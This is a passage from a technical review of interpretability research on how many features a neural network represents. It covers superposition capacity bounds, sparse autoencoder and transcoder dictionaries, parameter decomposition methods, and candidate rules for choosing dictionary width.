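A decoder with a ReLU can take the positive part of $h$ as feature 1 and the positive part of $-h$ as feature 2. It is wrong only when both features are present, because $h$ is then zero and it outputs zero for both. If each feature is independently present on 1% of tokens, this happens on one token in 10,000, and the decoder explains 99% of each feature's variance.

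A linear decoder can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant. It explains 50% of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are, because half the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature. If we say that $h$ holds a feature when a decoder can explain at least 90% of that feature's variance, then $h$ holds two features with the ReLU decoder and none with the linear one. A poor result from a linear decoder therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

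No decoder of any kind can separate combinations that add up to the same vector, as some do in the toy model's pentagon.

### Reading many features at once

A token in a language model probably has many active features. Suppose a linear decoder reads each feature along a fixed direction, called its probe, which is the same as the feature's own direction. If $k$ features are active with strengths of at most 1, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, the interference in any reading is at most $k\mu$. An overlap of at most $\varepsilon/k$ therefore keeps the interference within $\varepsilon$. By the packing formula, a width of $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for $m$ features. This width grows with the square of the number of active features.

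Garg and colleagues prove that no linear decoder can do much better. If it has to work for every combination of $k$ features, the width must be at least of the order of $k^2\log(m/k)/\log k$. Their proof considers how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Because all these responses pass through only $n$ numbers, if $n$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. So many pairs then interfere that some probe responds this strongly to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those push its reading in the same direction, and their combined interference exceeds the permitted error.

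The proof also covers probes that point in different directions from their features. Such probes can read features even when the feature directions aren't nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, but a linear decoder can still read every feature because the probes barely respond to the component the features share. The number of nearly perpendicular directions therefore doesn't strictly limit the number of readable features.

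Adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe doesn't remove the nearly quadratic requirement, even for features that are either present or absent. The ReLU helped in the two-feature example because its mistakes fell on a rare combination and hardly affected the average error, but here the decoder must get every combination right.

The required width falls sharply if the decoder may fail on unusual combinations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, analyse random directions with a random set of $k$ features present. Interference from different features partly cancels, so each reading is 1 or 0 plus noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/n}$. A single threshold classifies every feature correctly if the lowest reading among the present features is above the highest among the absent ones. Let $a_N$ be the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability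 $1/N$, which is roughly the largest of $N$ random draws. The threshold then starts to work at a width of about

$$n \approx k\,(a_k + a_m)^2$$

This is close to linear in $k$, since $a_k$ grows very slowly.

Sparse optimisation, a more powerful decoder, can do better still. Of all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation vector, it picks the one with the smallest total. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it exactly recovers every combination of $k$ features when the width is of the order of $k\log(m/k)$. For typical combinations of features with positive strengths, a width of about $2k\ln(m/k)$ is enough.

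The next table applies these formulas to 33.6 million features, the size of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The first row uses a permitted error of 0.5 and gives a width that is sufficient, though a smaller one might also work. The other rows are approximate.

| Decoder and requirement | 10 active | 100 active | 300 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, every combination | 28,000 | 2.8 million | 25 million |
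| Linear with a threshold, typical combinations | 450 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Sparse optimisation, typical combinations | 300 | 2,500 | 7,000 |

With 100 active features, a layer of 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for sparse optimisation to recover them but too narrow for the threshold to do so. The threshold better models what the next layer can do in one step, since a network doesn't run a search between layers. The one-pass encoder of an ordinary SAE has a similar limit, so it could miss features that sparse optimisation would recover.

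Random directions may also be more favourable than real ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 published matrices, 24 from SAE decoders and 16 from the feedforward blocks of a language model. For each matrix, it calculated how many features must be active before there is some feature that no linear decoder can read reliably. All 40 reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same number and dimension. This result concerns the worst combinations of active features, so typical combinations may be less affected.

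### Computing new features

A layer also has to compute features that were not in its input, such as "in French and about a dog" from "in French" and "about a dog". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing features can require far more resources than storing them.

Adler and Shavit's argument counts the weight settings a network needs. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ such pairs, depending on its weights. The same pairs can be ordered in $m'!$ ways, and each order needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, or roughly $m'\log_2 m'$. A network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers and bits per weight has on the order of $n^2$ bits. So $m'$ can be at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$, whereas the number of features a layer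 can store grows exponentially with $n$. The bound keeps the same order even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below half. They also construct networks that come close to the limit when at most two input features are active.

For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights contains about 268 million bits, enough for about 12 million outputs. A transformer layer of this width might have 200 million weights, which would raise the limit to about 125 million outputs, about four times the width of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

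This limit applies to an architecture that can be set up for any list of pairs, but a network built for one task can exceed it. Shi and colleagues cite a construction by Kaarel Hänni and others in which one layer makes every pairwise combination of its input features readable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, $n$ neurons are enough for about $n^4$ combinations. A layer can also pass on features that earlier layers computed, so the total number of features present can exceed the limit on new ones.

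The required width also depends on the permitted error. Li and colleagues study thresholds that detect whether two features are both present, when the total number of features, $m$, is far larger than $k$. If every answer must be right on almost all inputs, the width has to be about $2k\ln m$. If the average number of wrong answers must be close to zero, it has to be about $4k\ln m$. So if a given width allows $n$ features under the second requirement, it allows $n^2$ under the first. The requirements differ because a rare input can make a huge number of answers wrong at once. In one simulation, every answer was right on all 4,096 sampled inputs, although the calculated average was about $3 \times 10^{19}$ errors per input.

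### Finite precision

The storage limits so far all assume that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. Without that assumption, and with unlimited precision, the number of dimensions places almost no limit on how many features a network can hold. Li and colleagues point out that $2k$ numbers can encode any $k$ features from a list of any length. One way is to number the features, form a polynomial whose roots are the active features' numbers, and store its coefficients. But the coefficients become very large, and small errors in them matter.

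Real networks store each number with finite precision, which does limit how many features a layer can hold. If each of a layer's $n$ numbers lies between $-R$ and $R$, and two values must differ by at least $\delta$ to be distinguishable, the layer has at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^n$ distinguishable states. It needs a separate state for each combination of features that it has to tell apart.

Numerical precision alone allows a layer to hold far more features than any dictionary has latents. With 16 bits per number, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can hold 65,536 bits, while specifying which 100 of 33.6 million features are active takes fewer than 2,000 bits. If 100 features are active at a time, precision limits the layer to about $10^{199}$ features, or about $4 \times 10^{38}$ if each number has only eight distinguishable values.

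### Ceilings and counts

The threshold decoder gives a ceiling that is easier to compare with actual dictionaries. The table solves the formula of Li and colleagues for the number of features, again with 4,096 dimensions. (Anthropic has not published the dimension of Claude 3 Sonnet's layers.)

| Features active at once | Approximate ceiling | Compared with 33.6 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁷² times as many |
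| 50 | 800 billion | 23,000 times as many |
| 100 | 43,000 | 800 times fewer |

The last row doesn't show that a dictionary of 33.6 million latents is impossible. Its latents may be fragments or combinations of a smaller number of features, or the network may tolerate more errors than this calculation allows.

We don't know which row applies to a real network, because L0 depends on the SAE's settings. Features the dictionary missed also add to the interference. Li and colleagues calculate that if a decoder reads only a quarter of the active features, the layer must be four times as wide.

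How many features a network has depends on its training, so even a precise upper limit based on its size would not give the actual number. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet it has the same storage limits as a trained network with the same dimensions and numerical precision. A limit based on dimension alone would also be the same for the two Qwen models that have equally wide layers but differ greatly in size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a definite list of features exists and proves that it is unique under certain conditions, but still treats its length as unknown.

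The ceilings are more useful for checking whether two estimates are compatible. Adler and Shavit quote Templeton and colleagues, who thought their list of about 12 million features was probably "orders of magnitude short". If the true number were a billion, then by the threshold formula a layer of 4,096 dimensions could hold them only if no more than about 60 were usually active at once. Someone who believed that 100 were active would have to lower the estimate of a billion, assume a wider layer or a better decoder, or accept that the network often reads its own features incorrectly.

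## Would counting what the network uses in its computation give a fixed number?

A dictionary of activations describes both a network and the data passing through it, so its length depends on the text as well as on the sparsity penalty. The network's weights stay the same whatever text it reads, so some researchers want to count the parts it computes with, often called mechanisms. They hope that this number depends only on the network.

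Behaviour can't determine that number, because networks can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose a layer receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

$$\text{Network 1:}\quad s=\text{ReLU}(a+b),\quad t=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1),\quad \text{output}=s-2t$$

$$\text{Network 2:}\quad u=\text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad v=\text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad \text{output}=u+v$$

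Network 1 counts the inputs that are on and makes a correction when both are on. Network 2 detects "only $a$" and "only $b$". They give the same output for all four possible inputs, but they can be told apart by reading their weights. The example is therefore no objection to counting mechanisms, as long as the count is based on how the layer works.

### Replacing a layer

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Shi and colleagues put it in a separate family of methods for this reason. If a feedforward layer turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $\mathbf{y}$, training minimises

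$$\Bigl\|\mathbf{y}-\sum_{i=1}^{F}\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Bigr\|^2$$

while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most latents at zero. (The formula leaves out the offsets.)

A transcoder is trained only on inputs and outputs, so its training data would be identical for Networks 1 and 2. Sparsity favours latents for "only $a$" and "only $b$", because at most one of them is active at a time. These latents correctly describe Network 2's computation but not Network 1's.

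The count also still depends on the width of the dictionary. A transcoder can use ever more latents, each active on fewer inputs, to describe even a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on a language model with 67 million parameters. The number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to the width. In one comparison, 57% of the latents in the narrower dictionary had more than one match in the wider one.

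The same researchers checked whether transcoders reproduce each layer's computation. They replaced all four feedforward layers at once with transcoders they had trained on the original model's activations. The model's prediction loss rose by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received those original activations, but by about 3 when each received the slightly wrong activations produced by the transcoders before it. A faithful copy of each layer would do about equally well in both tests.

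Transcoders scale to large models, with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But that number is a dictionary width, as the SAE counts are.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. A weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple matrices, which researchers call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}, \qquad W\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C}(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c$$

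Each subcomponent measures the input along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and adds a multiple of another direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$, to the output. Many different sums of subcomponents give the same matrix, so the method adds the condition that the network should need few subcomponents on any one input.

Dan Braun and others introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. It estimates how much each component influences the output, keeps the $k$ most influential ones for each input, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. The researcher has to choose $k$. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of computing resources.

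Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) removes the need to choose $k$. It learns to predict an importance $g_c(\mathbf{x})$, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent on every input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(\mathbf{x})$ and 1. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss for one matrix is

$$\Bigl\|W-\sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\Bigr\|^2+\beta_1 D+\beta_2\sum_c g_c(\mathbf{x})^p$$

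where $D$ is the change in the network's output caused by the random scaling, and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $p$ are settings. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact. One with importance 0 may be present, absent or anything in between, so training can call it unimportant only if its presence makes no difference.

This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method made a separate subcomponent for each of a thousand inputs and marked only the matching one as important. The other 999 could still be partly switched on, and their contributions would ruin the output. This problem doesn't arise in an SAE, because its inactive latents are exactly zero.

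Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. For the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD used five of its 20 subcomponents, one for each feature, and shrank the rest to almost nothing. The researchers then inserted an extra layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. SPD used two subcomponents for that layer, the minimum for a matrix of rank two.

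Another test shows that the right number can be debatable even in a toy network. The network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It split their outgoing weights into 50, whereas APD had split them into 100. The researchers were at first unsure which answer was right. They now favour SPD's, partly because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and blame APD's result on a poor choice of $k$. But the 50 subcomponents always work together, so the researchers regard them as one mechanism, which gives a third count for the same matrix. SPD's count also changes with the setting $\beta_2$, and when this was too high, SPD split the outgoing weights into roughly one subcomponent per function.

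### A plateau in a language model

The 2026 paper applies an improved version, called VPD, to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of its 67-million-parameter model. Besides scaling unimportant subcomponents at random, VPD searches for the scalings that damage the output most. It also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. This is the best evidence so far that a count can be independent of the dictionary's size. SAEs on language models have produced no comparable result.

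The number still depends on other choices. The paper also gives a count of 9,972 for the same training run, because that count uses a different threshold for calling a subcomponent alive. The experiment varied only the number of subcomponents available. According to the researchers, a weaker penalty on subcomponents that are often important tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions.

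It is also unclear how much accuracy a count should require. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some supposedly unimportant subcomponents also matter in combination. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the model's output moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, but a 320-step search raised the divergence to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) point out that importance is a matter of degree, so a more accurate description of the network would include more subcomponents.

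VPD runs with different seeds also find different subcomponents. The average cosine between a direction and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. It was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with their usual training, but 0.44 for transcoders trained, like VPD, on the model's final output. The number of subcomponents VPD finds is therefore stable, even though the subcomponents themselves vary between runs. Transcoders with their usual training find more consistent features, but how many they find depends on the transcoder's width.

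No one has shown such a plateau in a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. They showed a judge model four examples on which a subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3-8B. VPD needs careful tuning, so better settings might improve these results.

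Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, scored 57% on Qwen3-8B. It trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output and uses a sparse dictionary of activations to decide which ones are active. But it drops the requirement that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination, which had discouraged splitting. They set the number of subcomponents in advance, using 36,864 for the Qwen matrix and 442,368 for all of GPT-2 small (6,144 for each of 72 matrices). They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so working with weights doesn't by itself make the count independent of the chosen width.

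### One network with two counts

Even with complete access to the weights, a network can have more than one good explanation. Suppose a network contains both of the earlier circuits, adds half of each output, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.25:

$$y=\tfrac{1}{2}(s-2t)+\tfrac{1}{2}(u+v)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | $t$ | $u$ | $v$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
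| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If we remove either circuit, the other still gives 0.5 in the two middle rows and 0 elsewhere. Every answer stays the same, so each circuit alone explains the network's behaviour.

SPD and VPD use a stricter test, which requires that the unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Let the parts be the four hidden units. In the last row, removing $t$ but keeping $s$ would raise $y$ to 1 and change the answer, so $t$ is important there. This rules out the explanation that uses only $u$ and $v$. But in the second row either $s$ or $u$ is enough, and in the third either $s$ or $v$ is, so we can still count two parts ($s$ and $t$) or three ($t$, $u$ and $v$).

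Both descriptions need one part in each of three rows, so a penalty on total importance is the same for both. VPD has an additional penalty, which adds $n\log_2(1+n)$ for each part that is fully important on $n$ inputs in a batch. With these four inputs as the batch, this penalty is about 4.2 for the two-part description and 3 for the three-part one, so VPD would favor three parts. The weights are the same in both cases, so the count depends on the choice of penalty.

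Maxime Méloux and others found similar ambiguity in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), when they enumerated candidate explanations for small networks that compute logical functions like this one. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network's internal activity.

Méloux and others discuss one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This is reasonable for many practical purposes, but it gives up on a single count, because explanations with different numbers of parts can predict equally well. Another reply is to set stricter criteria. This seems to help, since the stricter test in the example excluded one explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that only one will remain. Bushnaq and colleagues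 suspect that even their constraints may allow a space of equally good decompositions.

### A quantity that doesn't depend on the axes

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for something in the network that stays the same however one chooses the axes. They treat the layers as steps in time. They choose a list of $N$ functions of the activation vector, written $\Psi$, and use least squares to fit

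$$\Psi(\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(\mathbf{x}_\ell)+B\,\mathbf{w}_\ell$$

where $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ is what the attention mechanism brings in from other tokens. The list is closed if the next layer turns every function in it into a linear combination of functions already in it. An ordinary SAE's training objective doesn't include this condition, because it considers one layer at a time.

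Replacing the functions with mixtures of themselves changes the matrix $A$ but not its eigenvalues, which describe how patterns grow or shrink between layers. Rotational indeterminacy therefore doesn't affect the eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that the data determine the eigenvalues if the list of functions is closed and some further conditions hold, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. They call this spectral identifiability.

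Requiring the list to be closed doesn't fix the number of eigenvalues. Suppose a layer doubles a number $x$. The list containing only $x$ is closed and has one eigenvalue, 2. If we add $x^2$, the list is still closed and has eigenvalues 2 and 4, and adding $x^3$ gives a third, 8. There are always as many eigenvalues as independent functions in the list, so the count again depends on the researcher's choice. In the theorem, the eigenvalues are therefore a property of the network and the list together.

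Dhor and Chen tested the method on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. Activation vectors get longer from layer to layer, and in one test they compared the method's result with a separate measurement of this growth. When they added the logarithm of the length to the list, the method gave an eigenvalue of 1.14 for GPT-2, close to the measured growth of 1.11. For Qwen, the eigenvalue was 1.29 and the measured growth was 1.33.

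The patterns that go with the eigenvalues are less useful as explanations. Dhor and Chen used them to predict how removing parts of a model would affect a task in which it must choose the right name to complete a sentence. The patterns did better than random directions but worse than ordinary principal components. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object".

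The eigenvalues also depend on how one treats attention. Dhor and Chen count what attention brings in as an outside influence, although it is partly predictable from the token's own activation vector. Removing the predictable part shifted the eigenvalues five to nine times as much as they differed between two halves of the data.

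## Is there a principled rule for choosing the dictionary width?

A principled rule would give a width for a stated reason, and two researchers who applied it to the same network would get the same answer. Multiplying the layer's dimension by 16 is repeatable, but there is no particular reason for it. Factor analysis has rules for deciding how many factors to retain, and these suggest better candidates. Researchers have tried versions of most of these rules on SAEs, though usually to compare dictionaries rather than to choose a width.

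### Comparison with a network that has learned nothing

Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random data would produce. For an SAE, a researcher could replace the eigenvalue with a score for each latent, such as how well a short description predicts when the latent is active. A network with random weights could replace the random data. The researcher would then count the latents that score higher than, say, 95% of the latents from the random network.

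In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated each latent. For the larger models, scores were similar for the trained and random versions. On Pythia-160M, the results held for dictionaries from 16 to 128 times as wide as the layer.

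If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, 5% of the trained network's latents will pass the test whatever the network has learned. A dictionary of 16,384 latents would then keep about 800, and one of a million about 50,000. The count would be a fixed share of the width, which the rule was supposed to determine.

The trained networks may still have had features. A random network also receives a different vector for each word, so an SAE can find latents for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. A score based on this variety might work better. Stability across seeds might too, since Gerasimov and colleagues found very few stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights.

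The count would also depend on the choice of null. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise every time the word occurred. Descriptions of the resulting latents did little better than chance, so most ordinary latents would pass a comparison with them. Horn's random data represent a specific hypothesis, that the tests are uncorrelated, but interpretability researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent.

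In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead. They used real activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but limited what the SAEs could learn. Some SAEs kept their random starting directions throughout training. Others could change their directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A third kind had a fixed random encoder. The restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

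The SAEs whose directions could move a little came closest, but they are a weak null because they had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell from 85% to 58% in one comparison, and editing also got worse.

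Yet in one setting, fixed random directions detected concepts as well as learned ones did, and both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. A wider random dictionary could therefore score higher, so the score is a poor basis for choosing a width unless the researcher compares it with a random baseline of the same width. Neither team used its controls to choose a width.

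### Reconstruction of new data

A researcher could instead widen the dictionary until it stops getting better at reconstructing activations on text outside its training data. This corresponds to choosing the number of factors that best predicts other people's answers. The table shows five of the eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2. Replacing the activation vector with the average vector damages GPT-2's predictions, and the last column gives the share of that damage avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead.

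| Width | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Testing on new text would probably not change this pattern much, because the SAEs had so much training data. The widest has about 151 million weights. It was trained on 300 million tokens of 768 numbers each, which is about 1,500 numbers per weight. By comparison, the eight-factor model of the Colorado students' values had 26 answers per parameter. Even in the widest SAE, the average latent was active on about 134,000 training tokens.

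With this much data, the estimation error that limits the number of factors in a small sample almost disappears. Preacher and colleagues point out that the model closest to the truth is then often the one that predicts best. For an SAE, however, both closeness to the truth and predictive accuracy favour the widest dictionary the training budget allows.

The rule is reasonable for someone who wants the most accurate reconstruction on a given budget, but the width it gives depends on the budget as much as on the network. A researcher with less data would stop at a smaller width, as the Llama experiments of Koriagin and colleagues showed.

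### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to someone else. The sender transmits the list of directions once. For each token, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, among those that reconstruct the vectors to within a fixed error. This is the minimum description length principle. If each strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $F$ latents, the cost per token is at most about

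$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 F)$$

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same accuracy, but each one takes more bits to specify. The total number of bits can therefore be lowest at an intermediate width.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the vector's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text would take about 2,006 bits by the same formula. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 F$ instead of adding them.) The comparison favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

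Widening the dictionary adds little to the description length. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the description if it reduces the number of active latents from 65 to 62. Sending 25,000 directions at 7 bits per number takes about 134 million bits, which is less than half a bit per token when spread over 300 million tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on SAEs for images of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries had latents for small fragments or dots, and very wide ones had latents that resembled whole digits. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. They also cite an experiment by Trenton Bricken and others on artificial data, in which a related measure changed direction at the correct number of features. These results are encouraging,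 but the researcher has to set the permitted error first. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared only the three settings above and did not search for the best width.

The answer also depends on the code. Suppose again that every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, and that all nine combinations are equally common. Suppose also that every active latent has the same strength, so we only need to send which latents are active. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two latents per input, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one.

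| Code for the active latents | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0 \times \log_2$ of the width | 5.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| A separate on/off signal for every latent | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits |
| One number for the whole set of active latents | 3.91 bits | 3.17 bits |
| One colour out of three, one shape out of three | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

In the first row, the six latents take $2\log_2 6$ bits and the nine combinations take $\log_2 9$, so the nine combinations have the shorter code. The third row takes fewer bits for six latents because the order of the two doesn't matter, which leaves only 15 possible pairs. Nine of those pairs occur and six, such as "red and blue", never do. The last code uses this by sending a colour and a shape, at $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits each, and takes the same number of bits with either dictionary. The dictionary with six latents then has the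 shorter total description, because it has fewer directions to send.

Under the first code, the smaller dictionary uses fewer bits in total only when there are few inputs. If each direction takes 5,376 bits, as in the GPT-2 example, the larger dictionary's three extra directions take 16,128 bits. The larger dictionary saves two bits per input, so it makes up for them after 8,064 inputs. To get the answer six, the researcher has to choose a code that treats colour and shape as separate groups, which requires already knowing something about how the features are organised.

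A similar calculation shows when description length prevents unwanted splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features that an SAE can represent with two latents, or with three: "only A", "only B" and "both". Suppose each feature occurs on 10% of tokens and the code sends a separate on/off signal for every latent. If the features are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954, so two are better. If both features occur together on 5% of tokens, two latents still take 0.938 bits but three take only 0.859. The best number of latents therefore depends on correlations in the text, even if the network handles the two features separately in both cases.

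### Stability across seeds

If the purpose is to report features that other researchers can reproduce, the width could be the one at which separately trained dictionaries agree best. But this can mean the largest share of stable latents or the largest number of them. In the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the two versions give different answers:

| Model and layer | Width with the largest stable share | Width with the most stable latents |
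|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 (45%) | 65,536 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 32,768 (57%) | 65,536 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 (68%) | 65,536 |

These were the narrowest, middle and widest dictionaries in the comparison, so five of the six answers lie at one end of the range or the other. For GPT-2, the stable share is also almost the same at all three widths, so it gives little reason to choose one over another.

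Training many SAEs and keeping every direction that recurs often enough would replace the choice of dictionary width with two choices, the recurrence threshold and the width of the source SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from pooled latents that did about as well as an ordinary SAE on standard benchmarks, but they fixed its width in advance, and the SAEs that supplied the pool also had a chosen width.

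### Performance on a named task

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, evaluated more than 200 SAEs with eight measures. They trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and also tested existing ones of up to a million. In one task, they take a classifier that has learned to predict people's professions partly from their gender, remove a few latents related to gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at using the relevant information. Another task is to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge.

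Wider dictionaries generally reconstructed the activation vectors better, but they could be worse at keeping concepts separate. One likely reason is absorption, which leaves a general concept spread over many specific latents. The best width may also depend on the SAE's design, since the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs at separating concepts grew with width.

Once someone has chosen a task and a measure of success, they can find the best dictionary width by experiment, so Leask and colleagues' description of the choice as "subjective" seems too strong in that case. On several SAEBench tasks, methods that don't use an SAE do better than any dictionary, so the best choice for those tasks is not to train a dictionary.

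A width chosen this way doesn't have to correspond to anything in the network. If random directions detect a concept well enough, a researcher who only wants a detector has no reason to reject them. The rule also requires examples with known answers, so it can't show which width is best for finding concepts that nobody has thought to test for.

### Letting a model infer the number

Bayesian statisticians can treat the number of features as another unknown. They begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible number, and update it with the data.

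A well-known prior for this purpose is the Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005. Token $i$ can have features that occurred on earlier tokens, and it also adds $\alpha/i$ new ones on average, where $\alpha$ is the average number of features per token. After $N$ tokens, the expected total is about $\alpha(\ln N + 0.58)$. With 65 features per token and 300 million tokens, the total is about 1,300, and each doubling of the data adds another 45. The data can move the estimate away from this figure, but the prior assumes that the number of features keeps growing as tokens are added.

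Related clustering models can give the wrong number of clusters no matter how much data there is. In a Dirichlet process mixture, each data point either joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved in 2013 that even when all the data come from a single Gaussian cluster, the probability that this model assigns to there being only one cluster can go to zero as the data grow.

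A simple case shows part of the reason. With a common setting of the prior, the probability that all $n$ points belong to one cluster is $1/n$. The probability that one particular point is alone and the rest are together is $1/(n(n-1))$. Any of the $n$ points could be the lone one, so the total probability of having one lone point is $1/(n-1)$. Before any data are seen, this arrangement is about as likely as a single cluster. A cluster with only one point can fit that point reasonably well, so more data don't rule it out. Arrangements with several tiny clusters add more alternatives.

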